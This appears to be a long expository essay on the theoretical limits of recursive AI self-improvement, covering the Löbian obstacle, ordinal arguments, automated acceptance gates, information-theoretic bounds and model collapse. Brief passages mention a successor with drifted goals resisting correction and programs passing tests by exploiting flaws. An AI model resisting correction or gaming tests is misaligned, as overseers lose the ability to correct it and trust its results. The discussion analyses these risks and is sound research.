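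Still, the design is a good reply to the simplest version of the circularity objection. Checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one, so a machine of modest ability could correctly approve a far more capable successor if a search eventually produced the proof.

However, a Gödel machine can't make an improvement unless it can prove that the change is useful. In 1931 Gödel showed that if a consistent system of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a program can list the axioms, then some true statements have no proof in that system. Some rewrites may be useful only because such a statement is true, and the machine would never make them, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs were too long for it to find.

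Schmidhuber wasn't worried that a Gödel machine would have to pass up improvements it couldn't prove were worthwhile, because he thought humans couldn't do much in such cases either. But engineers often adopt improvements without such a proof. Suppose a faster subroutine gives correct answers only if some conjecture about whole numbers is true, and the conjecture has held in the first trillion cases. An engineer might reasonably install it, but a Gödel machine could do so only if its axioms allowed it to prove that the expected gain outweighed the risk.

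### Why trusting one's own proofs is a problem

A proof that a rewrite is useful has to account for everything the rewritten machine will do, including later rewrites it will make because it has proved them useful. The original machine can't check those later proofs in advance, especially if its successor is much cleverer, so it has to trust them in general. Similarly, a weak chess player can be confident of losing to a strong program without being able to predict its moves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this kind of trust under the name "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

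Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and is considering whether to build a successor with the same policy. It needs to prove a general principle:

for every action, if the successor can prove that the action is safe, then it is safe.

If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent is in effect trying to prove that its own proofs are reliable. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it can't do this in general. According to Löb's theorem, if a theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ itself. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a formal derivation, which in words runs roughly like this:

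1. Write a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ is true". The methods behind quines make such a sentence possible.
2. Suppose L is provable. The theory can then also prove that L is provable, because it can check proofs. Combined with L, this gives a proof of φ. The theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
3. By assumption, the theory also proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true". So it proves "if L is provable, then φ is true".
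4. But that is L, so the theory has proved L.
5. The theory can therefore prove that L is provable, and with step 3 it proves φ.

If a theory could prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true" for every statement φ, then by this argument it could prove every φ, including "0 = 1". Its proofs would then be no evidence that a statement is true.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle. They studied agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, like a tile that repeats across a floor. According to Hibbard's summary in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), each agent can approve a successor only if the successor's theory can prove less than the agent's own.

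For example, let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀ can trust one using T₉, which can trust one using T₈. After ten generations, the agent uses T₀ and can't trust a successor that also uses T₀. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ leads to the same problem after 1,000 generations.

A weaker theory doesn't necessarily make an agent less capable. An agent with T₉ could design the same bridges and chips as one with T₁₀, because engineering almost never depends on the missing axiom, and it could do so a million times faster. The obstacle limits only what an agent can prove about its successor, and doesn't show that the successor would be untrustworthy.

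There are several ways to avoid the obstacle, each with a drawback. Ahrenbach shows that the derivation needs an agent that can consider self-referential sentences, believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes every logical truth and, whenever it believes something, believes that it does. Dropping the last condition, for instance, makes the argument fail at step 2 but gives the agent a less complete view of its own mind. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent can't affirm that even its reasoning before the modification was sound. As a solution, it proposes that agents reason about what they are entitled to assert instead of about what is true.

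Hibbard argues that the problem disappears in a finite universe. He estimates that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years. Any question about a successor therefore concerns a finite number of possibilities, and a theory that describes only those cannot contradict itself. He is right that checking every case would in principle settle such questions, but no machine could check so many. The agent would still have to rely on general arguments, which it might not find. *Embedded Agency* reports that positive results so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as agents that accept any outcome above a fixed standard.

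### Alexander's descending ladder

Samuel Alexander used related mathematics to argue that a single designer can't produce an endless series of successors it fully understands and trusts. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives a rigorous proof, and *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a more accessible one. He ranks agents with ordinal numbers, which continue past the whole numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2 and far larger ordinals.

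Alexander represents ordinals with computer programs. A program is a notation for an ordinal if all its outputs are also such notations, and it represents the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs represent.

| Program | Output | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | Nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | The program for 0 | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that never stops | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
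| A program that prints that loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |

An agent's level is the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs that it knows to be notations. Suppose that agent X creates agent Y, that neither believes anything false, and that X knows both Y's code and the fact that Y is truthful. Alexander argues as follows:

1. If Y had forever to list programs that it knew to be notations, its code would determine the list.
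2. Since X knows the code, it can write a program P that outputs exactly this list. It doesn't have to run Y or P.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list is a notation. Therefore X knows that P is one too.
4. P's ordinal is above those of everything on Y's list, so it equals Y's level.
5. X's level is above that of every notation it knows, including P. So X's level is higher than Y's.

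No series of ordinals can decrease forever. A series that starts at ω + 1 can move to ω, but its next step must be to a whole number, such as a billion, and after that it has at most a billion steps left. So there can be no endless chain of agents in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next. Alexander notes that this holds even if one rejects his measure of intelligence.

The ban on endless chains still allows a chain of any finite length, because the first whole number in the series can be as large as anyone likes. A chain of a billion successors would be long enough for any intelligence explosion that people have forecast.

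The level is also a poor measure of the intelligence that matters in practice. It depends on what an agent would know after reasoning forever, so speed doesn't affect it. X can rank higher than Y even if Y solves in a second a problem that would take X a billion years. Alexander accepts that a successor might be much faster and better at solving problems, and that an agent might be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals. He defends the measure by arguing that naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity and the ability to generalise. That may be true of people, but Y could lack one abstract axiom about large ordinals and still be qualitatively superintelligent.

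The theorem also requires X to know that Y will never believe a mathematical falsehood, which a designer can rarely know about a complicated system. If X gives Y an extra axiom that is probably true but X can't prove, Y may reach a higher level than X. Y could also learn from the world after X creates it. Alexander replies that one could tell X everything Y has observed and then compare them again. But this shows only that a better-informed X would outrank Y, not that the original X does.

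Alexander allows an exception. If two agents each write part of a successor and keep their part secret, neither knows its full code, so the successor can outrank both. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, that no line of organisms can continue forever without some members having two parents. A single AI can't necessarily exploit the exception by splitting into two collaborators. If the AI could work out from the collaborators' code what successor they would build, and that the successor would be truthful, the AI would still outrank it.

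The exception shows that the theorem depends little on the successor's abilities. Two teams could produce the same code, one working openly and the other split into halves that keep their work secret from each other. The theorem would apply only to the first case, even though the two successors were identical. The theorem therefore limits how much a designer can know about a successor of higher rank, but it doesn't limit what a designer can build.

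### The program that is good if rejected

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) analyses self-improvement with an automated gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed successor. The gate could be a test suite or an AI reviewer, and it must always reach a verdict. Ideally, it would accept every improvement and reject everything else. Theorem 1 states that no gate can do both for every possible pair of programs.

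The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise, including when it runs forever, it scores 0. Let the current program *p* be one that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The proposed successor *q* does the following:

1. It obtains its own code, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It runs the gate on the pair *p* and *q*.
3. If the gate accepts *q*, it outputs 0. If the gate rejects *q*, it outputs 1.

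| Verdict on *q* | Output of *q* | Is *q* better than *p*? | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | The gate has accepted a program that is no better |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | The gate has blocked an improvement |

The gate couldn't determine what *q* does by running it, because *q* begins by running the gate, which would begin by running *q* again, and neither would ever finish.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that one possible behaviour scores higher than another. As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. They add an explicit construction of the troublesome candidate and extend the result to other kinds of gate:

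- A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, whenever there is one, also fails in some cases.
- So does a gate that makes random choices, if its chance of error must be at most one in three for every pair.
- Hiding the gate's code may prevent anyone from constructing *q*, but *q* still exists.

Theorem 1 gives the circularity objection little support. It applies to every automated judge that always reaches a verdict, including one far more intelligent than the programs it judges, so the limit doesn't come from judging something more intelligent than oneself. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a person, since a person is not a computable procedure that always finishes. But if a computer could in principle simulate a reviewer who always reached a verdict, that reviewer would also be wrong about some program, so an outside judge has no advantage here over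 a system that judges its own successor.

The theorem also rules out only a gate that is right about every possible program. A gate could still be right about every program that anyone actually proposes. A gate can also be guaranteed to accept no bad proposals, or to miss no improvements, if it doesn't have to do both. One that accepts only proposals with valid proofs, as a Gödel machine does, never accepts a bad one if its axioms are true. But Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. In their example, some current programs run forever but nobody can prove that they do, so nobody can prove that a successor is better.

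### Tests with a time limit

Moser and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, runs each program for at most *T* steps, and counts a program as successful only if it finishes in time. The gate can then try them all and is guaranteed to find an improvement in the timed score if there is one. The program *q* is no longer a problem, because it has to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than *T* steps, so *q* runs out of time and scores 0.

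The guarantee covers only the timed score, though, and this can rise while true quality falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that shows how. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Right and fast | Right but too slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
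| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each version solves one more task within the time limit but loses the ability to solve another. The gate accepts every change because its test doesn't count tasks solved after the limit. After five changes, a program that could solve all ten tasks can solve only five, even though nobody has tried to deceive the gate and no program refers to itself.

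The damage in this example is limited because a program that solves a task in time has really solved it. The true score can therefore never be lower than the timed score, and this minimum rises as the timed score does. This doesn't always hold for real tests, since a program may pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss in their example. It is still an open question how quickly such losses could grow if the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

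### Evidence instead of proof

Most of these results concern proof, or guarantees that cover every possible case, and a self-improving system might need neither. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a human-level reasoner would treat changes to itself like any other decision under logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that logic alone determines. For example, a person who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi can still bet on it sensibly. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy assessed this research in 2016, a reviewer agreed with Christiano but thought people could reasonably disagree. Working systems already rely on evidence. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes one designed to estimate a version's potential for further improvement.

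Test results can be very strong evidence that a successor is better. Suppose a system solves 60% of problems of a certain kind, and its successor solves 90 out of 100 new ones. If the successor were no better, the chance of a result this good would be less than one in a billion.

The judge also doesn't have to be able to solve the problems. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand is harder than multiplying 83 by 97 to check them. Similarly, a system can verify many mathematical proofs and computer programs that it could never have found. Such a system can discover that it was wrong, unlike the driver who compares her fuel gauge only with itself.

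But small risks can add up over many changes. If each change has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of avoiding any such fault is about 90% over ten changes, but only about 0.004% over a thousand. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to Christiano, suggests making only a few dozen major improvements in this way. The resulting system, perhaps 10 or 100 times as capable, would look for a more reliable method before going further.

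This worry is most serious for the system's goals, which were the main concern of the research on the Löbian obstacle. A successor with the wrong goals may resist correction. Losses of ability are usually easier to repair, because a system that has kept its earlier versions can go back to one once it notices a problem. A system could become qualitatively superintelligent even if its goals drifted, though the result might be disastrous.

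A system has much weaker evidence about its successor's ability when checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. If a successor proposes an economic policy whose effects will take twenty years to appear, its predecessor has no quick test and may have to judge the policy by how convincing the argument for it sounds. A more capable successor could also be better at making a bad argument convincing, so the circularity objection still largely applies in such cases.

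## Whether thinking alone can add information

If a policy takes twenty years to show results, even a more intelligent system has to wait for them, unless it can work them out from what it already knows. The objection about external information depends on how often it can do that. Some critics of the intelligence explosion think it rarely can, and several theorems seem to show that a system with no outside input can gain almost nothing. The theorems are sound, but the best-known ones measure information in ways that ignore the computation needed to extract it.

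### The argument over "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading every published paper and reflecting on them. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, and fast simulations don't remove the delay, because someone has to check them against real cells. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask, but he denies that great discoveries would follow within hours or days.

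His argument combines a point about information with a point about time, and only the first counts against self-improvement in a closed loop. An AI system that ran its own laboratories would have plenty of external signals but might still have to wait for cells to grow.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, mostly addresses the point about time. A superintelligence could make experiments smaller, run them in parallel and choose them better, so that ten might be as useful as a thousand. One robotic system already tests 1,536 compounds at once. The reply addresses the point about information by citing inventions that people had the means to make long before they did. The Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783.

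The same reply describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. This is weak evidence that a good reasoner needs little data, because the participants already knew Napoleon's face, which nobody could have learned from that picture. Picking one famous person out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2016) answers Hibbard's similar argument that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that learners need feedback but can often get it from records. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games, guessing each move before they look it up, than playing live opponents. An AI could similarly test its model of human behaviour against videos, forums and scientific papers. Sotala thinks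 it could master mathematics and software security with little interaction, but would probably need new experiments in physics. This answers the point about time well, but a record is still an external signal, so a system that downloads one is not in a closed loop.

Sotala's evidence from forecasting bears more directly on what thinking can add. In a tournament on predicting world events, the best participants, called superforecasters, outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. They were also more accurate about events 300 days ahead than other participants were about events 100 days ahead. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so much of their advantage must have come from how they used the facts they had. But some things are hard to predict however well a person reasons. Philip Tetlock, who studied the superforecasters, had earlier found that experts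 were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky made a much bolder case in a 2008 story, "That Alien Message". The stars begin to flicker in a code, and a human race far cleverer than today's slowly receives a series of pictures. The senders are running our universe as a simulation, and time passes much more slowly for them, so people can think for years about each picture. They work out much of the senders' physics from the first few. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence might be in a similar position with respect to us. He added that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

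In a 2023 critique, the blogger titotal argued that simpler hypotheses would explain such a clip better. The small size of relativistic effects supports this. For an apple near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by about one part in a billion, or a nanometre over a one-metre fall. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the picture is about a million times too coarse to show the difference.

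Yudkowsky claimed that a reasoner watching an apple fall through a camera would consider general relativity, not that it would believe it. But a reasoner that lists every fairly simple theory will list general relativity without seeing any apple. It needs data to find out which theory on the list is true, and no amount of thought can recover evidence that the camera didn't record.

### What the data processing inequality forbids

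Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives this last point an exact form. Uncertainty about a quantity X is its entropy, *H*(X), measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

*I*(X; Y) = *H*(X) − *H*(X | Y).

Suppose a witness reports the result of a coin toss and is right 90% of the time. The report reduces the uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to about 0.47, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information. If the witness tells a friend, who also passes the message on correctly 90% of the time, the friend's version is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. The friend's version can't carry more than 0.53 bits about the toss, however cleverly the friend edits the report.

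Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this rule to AI systems that train on their own output. Let X be what the system should learn about, D the data it has, and Z the model it ends up with. In a closed loop, Z depends on D and perhaps on random numbers, but on nothing else connected with X. The proof has four steps:

1. There are two ways to divide up what D and Z together reveal about X, and the totals must be equal: *I*(X; D) + *I*(X; Z | D) = *I*(X; Z) + *I*(X; D | Z).
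2. In a closed loop, *I*(X; Z | D) is zero, because anyone who knows D learns nothing more about X from Z.
3. So *I*(X; Z) = *I*(X; D) − *I*(X; D | Z).
4. The last term can't be negative, so *I*(X; Z) ≤ *I*(X; D).

This is the data processing inequality. Now suppose a model Z₁ writes training data, and a successor Z₂ learns from that data alone. By the same reasoning,

*I*(X; Z₂) ≤ *I*(X; Z₁),

and since this holds for every later round too, further rounds don't help. Random numbers don't help either, unless they have some connection with X. With an external signal S, the bound becomes

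*I*(X; Z₂) ≤ *I*(X; Z₁) + *I*(X; S | Z₁).

In the coin example, a second witness who saw the toss independently raises the total from 0.53 bits to 0.74.

A closed loop therefore can't discover the mass of a particle if nothing in its starting information bears on that mass. But the inequality doesn't rule out every useful gain. Suppose a system has an encrypted file and the key. Decrypting the file adds no mutual information, because the file and the key already determine the text, but the system can't use the text until it has decrypted it. The inequality is also trivial for facts that logic alone determines. The billionth digit of pi has no entropy in Shannon's theory, so calculating it adds no information in that sense, even though the person who calculates it learns something.

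Li and colleagues count proof checkers and test suites as external signals, and they credit such signals with successes like medal-standard results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker is a fixed program whose verdicts follow from its code and the proofs it is given. If its code is 100,000 bits long, it can add at most 100,000 bits of mutual information, however many of the system's own proofs it checks. It seems more accurate to credit the model's improvement mainly to a large amount of computation, which the checker guided.

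### How little a program gains by running

Another measure of information, Kolmogorov complexity, applies to a single object instead of an uncertain quantity. The complexity of *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

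The computer scientist Matt Mahoney used this measure in 2008 to argue that self-improvement has a severe limit. He defined the process narrowly. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, quotes him as saying that it "does not make use of external information not available at the start", which excludes evolution and human education. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney proved that the complexity of the *n*th program in a self-improving series grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. A similar argument applies to a single program that runs without input:

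1. Let *p* be the program and *xₙ* its complete state after *n* steps.
2. Anyone who knows *p* and *n* can reproduce *xₙ* by running *p* for *n* steps.
3. So *K*(*xₙ*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*n*) + *c*, where *c* is the length of the instruction "run this program for that many steps".
4. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a little to mark where the number ends.

A program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps can therefore gain only about 100 bits, which would fit in 13 characters of text. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run it.

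A machine can produce one more complex than itself by this measure too. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes an example from Peter de Blanc of a machine that copies itself but adds one to a model number stored in the copy's memory. Its descendants are all different, and only a finite number of machines have a complexity below any given limit, so some descendants must be more complex than the original. The added complexity is just the model number, so these descendants are no better at anything.

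The example shows that complexity is a poor measure of ability, and some very capable programs also have low complexity. A chess program that examines every possible continuation would play perfectly with enough time, yet it can be a few pages long. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes a similar point about universal programs, which are short but can simulate any other program when given its code.

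Complexity does matter for one kind of guarantee. Mahoney's *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement* cites a 2006 proof by Shane Legg. To be able to learn to predict every computable sequence of complexity up to *n*, a predictor must itself have a complexity of about *n* bits. A closed loop could therefore extend such a guarantee only very slowly. But the proof relies on a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one predicted. A system could be qualitatively superintelligent and still fail to predict sequences of that kind.

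Yampolskiy gives an informal proof that a program can't deliberately improve itself. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, rewrites its own code and then solves it. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so the program could solve it from the start, which contradicts the assumption. The proof is valid only if "can solve" allows unlimited time, in which case a program's abilities include those of every successor it could build unaided. But *Contra Anton* points out that a successor may run much faster than its predecessor could simulate it, so it may solve problems that its predecessor could never solve in practice.

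### Whether an agent can improve its own assumptions

Mahoney's bound applies to any program. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks specifically at prediction, which many other abilities depend on. He imagines an agent that starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis before any data, and updates it using Bayes' theorem as data arrive. He lists four ways to make better predictions and a limit on each.

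| What the agent could improve | Limit on improving it by self-modification |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | They can't be better than exact |
| Speed | The hardware sets a maximum |
| Prior | The agent has no intelligent way to revise it |
| Data | The agent has to interact with its environment to get more |

An agent that changes a probability because of evidence is making an ordinary update. If it changes its prior without evidence, it should expect the new prior to be worse. For example, an agent that believes the chance of rain is 70% but starts forecasting 80% should expect to lose about 0.04 bits of accuracy per forecast.

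This is correct for an agent that has already worked out everything its beliefs imply, but no real agent has done that. It may notice that two of its probabilities contradict each other, or prove a conjecture about whole numbers to which it had given an even chance. It should then revise its probabilities, even though it has received no new data. In practice, agents are also far from the limit on accuracy. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so an exact update can be too slow to be practical, and an agent has a lot of room to find better approximations.

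Benthall also questions Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence,

d*I*/d*t* = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where recalcitrance is how strongly a system resists improvement. If both increase linearly with intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear instead of exponential. Benthall concludes that there would then be no explosion. But linear growth has no ceiling, so the system could still become qualitatively superintelligent, only later.

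### Why new expressive power needs more data

A system that lacks a concept may need to widen the range of hypotheses it can represent. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that this has a drawback. In the paper's example, a learner uses the sign of a polynomial to label points on a line as plus or minus. It may raise the polynomial's degree when that improves its score on the examples it has.

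A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign up to *d* times, so it can fit any labels for *d* + 1 points. That number of points, *d* + 1, is the learner's capacity, which statisticians call its VC dimension. A learner using a polynomial of degree 9 can match the labels of ten examples perfectly even if someone chose them by tossing a coin, so a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that it will label the next point correctly.

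Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume the examples are independent and come from a fixed source. They call a task learnable if some number of examples is enough to find a nearly best rule with high probability, whatever the source. A self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the whole set of rules it could reach has limited capacity. Without a limit, a series of changes that each look beneficial can make a learnable task unlearnable. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by some margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the number of examples.

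The number of examples needed for such a guarantee grows roughly in proportion to capacity. If a system overcomes the missing-concepts objection by gaining expressive power, the objection about external information may therefore become more serious, because the system needs more data to tell its new hypotheses apart.

The theorem is about a worst-case guarantee, though, and learners often succeed without one. A learner that prefers simple rules can eventually learn a polynomial rule of any degree, though it can't know beforehand how many examples it will need. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, yet they often predict well on real data.

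### Structure that a limited observer can use

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures of information miss something important because both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For example, AlphaZero learned games from their short rules through a simple training procedure, so its weights have low Kolmogorov complexity even though they enable superhuman play. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which depends on the observer's computing power.

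To define it, consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a given time limit. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ (1 / P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data, given the program's predictions. The epiplexity is the length of the best program. The other term, for that same program, is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity thus measures the structure that the observer could learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what would still look random to it.

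| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A simple repeated pattern | Low | Low |
| Randomly generated passwords | Low | High |
| Output of a good pseudorandom generator with a secret seed | Low | High |
| Photographs of animals | High | Some |

The time limit matters because an observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and find that a very short program produces the whole pseudorandom sequence. With a realistic limit, the observer can't distinguish the sequence from coin tosses.

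Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and recording its prediction error during training. The rough estimate is the area between the error curve and its final level. Suppose the error falls steadily from 3 bits per symbol to 1 over the first 500,000 symbols and then stays there. The region is a triangle with an area of ½ × 500,000 × 2 = 500,000 bits. If the data are coin tosses, the error stays at about 1 bit from the start and the area is close to zero, because there is nothing to learn.

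In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues use cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Running the rules is pure computation, so it adds almost no Kolmogorov complexity. But the researchers report that it can increase both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, because the resulting patterns may contain structure that a network can learn as well as apparent randomness.

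Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, produces such structure. Its rules specify only how each cell changes based on its own state and its neighbours', but running it produces gliders, small patterns that move one cell diagonally every four steps. An observer that recognises a glider can predict that it will move 100 cells diagonally in 400 steps, if nothing is in its way, without simulating the steps in between. Computation has given the observer a useful idea that is not stated in the rules.

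The order of the data matters too. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although both versions contain the same Shannon information. Finzi and colleagues found that models learned more from some orderings and performed better on new tasks, even when their training error was higher.

None of this contradicts the data processing inequality or the logarithmic bound, because epiplexity is a different quantity from the ones they limit. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity doesn't measure usefulness. A network might learn a lot of structure from the Game of Life without learning anything more about cells in a human body. But the results count against the claim that thinking only rearranges what a system already contains, if that means thinking can't produce anything new and useful.

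### When copying a model improves it

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that training a successor to imitate its predecessor's output doesn't amount to improvement, because a perfect imitation is only a copy and an imperfect one is different but not necessarily better. The subtitle makes the broader claim that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but Zenil and colleagues describe their central thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem.

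They also correct two formulations that they call too strong. One is that the share of outside data in each round must stay above some fixed minimum. In a simple model, each version is a mixture of outside data, with a share of *α*, and the previous version. After each round, a fraction 1 − *α* of the original error remains. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining error after the round with a share of 1/1,000 is

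1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1,000 = 1/1,000.

The error therefore approaches zero even though the share of outside data does too. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the original error always remains. A self-improving system might need very little outside information per round, provided the sum of the shares grows without limit.

The other correction is that a learner can't get around the data processing inequality by preferring short programs. Zenil and colleagues add that when computing power is limited, different representations and search methods can make different parts of the same information accessible. Finzi and colleagues make a similar argument.

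Zenil and colleagues also tested whether language models predict the way Solomonoff induction would. This is an ideal method, impossible to compute exactly, that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. If a predictor that mixes methods in this way gives 10% of its weight to a simple method based on counting symbols, its probability for any sequence is at least a tenth of that method's, so it can never fall more than log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, behind. The researchers had 26 language models predict streams of digits. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple method, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

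This is good evidence that the models don't directly weigh up programs as the ideal method does. It is much weaker evidence about agents that write programs, run them and check the results. Zenil and colleagues use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models, even when a neural network does it. They say developers have already built such methods into recent systems, including Fable and Astra. If so, the systems people now expect to improve themselves already meet the condition in the subtitle at least partly.

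### What needs observation and what needs computation

A system that lacks a fact may be missing an observation or a calculation. Some facts, such as the strength of a newly discovered force or whether a new drug damages the liver, don't follow from anything the system knows. It can narrow the possibilities by reasoning, but it needs an observation to choose among those that remain. Other facts, such as the factors of a large number, the best move in a chess position or a faster way to sort a list, follow from what it already knows. To work these out, the system needs only a good method and enough computing power, though it may never have either.

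Scientific discoveries often need both reasoning and new data. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments. Kelly was therefore too pessimistic about what a mind can discover by reading. But Swanson's proposal was only a hypothesis, and the evidence that the treatment helped came from a clinical trial.

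AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, shows how much an AI system can infer from a large stock of observations. It learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over several decades. It can now predict many other structures accurately without a new measurement for each one. Language models train on an even broader stock, a large part of what people have written. Nobody knows how many useful conclusions people have yet to draw from this text.

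Much of the work of redesigning an AI system is computation. The code and the data determine how well a new learning rule trains a given network, so a system can test the rule by running it, without new information about the outside world. The objection about external information is therefore weaker against a system that redesigns its own thinking than against one that tries to cure ageing in a day.

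The new design would still need to work on more than the examples it was trained on. To check this, the system could set aside part of its starting data only for testing. This would work well for a while, but if the system used the same test data to choose among thousands of designs, it would increasingly favour designs that happened to suit those examples. A system with access to the world could collect new examples, but one in a closed loop could only generate its own, which would reflect any mistakes it already made about the world.

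## Experiments in which models train on their own output

A language model can write practice examples almost without limit, so researchers can test directly whether training on them improves it. In the first tests, models usually got worse. Since 2025 several teams have built training loops that improve a model without human-written exercises, but the gains are modest and, in most of these loops, start to shrink within 15 rounds.

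### Two warnings from 2024

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a series of models degrades when each one learns from text that the previous one generated. In this process, called model collapse, rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose 1% of the animals in a model's training data are zebras, and the model learns this proportion exactly and then generates 100 examples of animals to train its successor. The chance that none of them is a zebra is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, zebras are missing from the successor's training data, so later models in the series can't learn about them from its output.

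*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that stabilised training on a model's own output by mixing in real data or letting it accumulate. Selecting which outputs to train on can also help. If a model gets 60% of its sums right and a checker throws out the wrong ones, the remaining examples are more accurate than the model's usual output.

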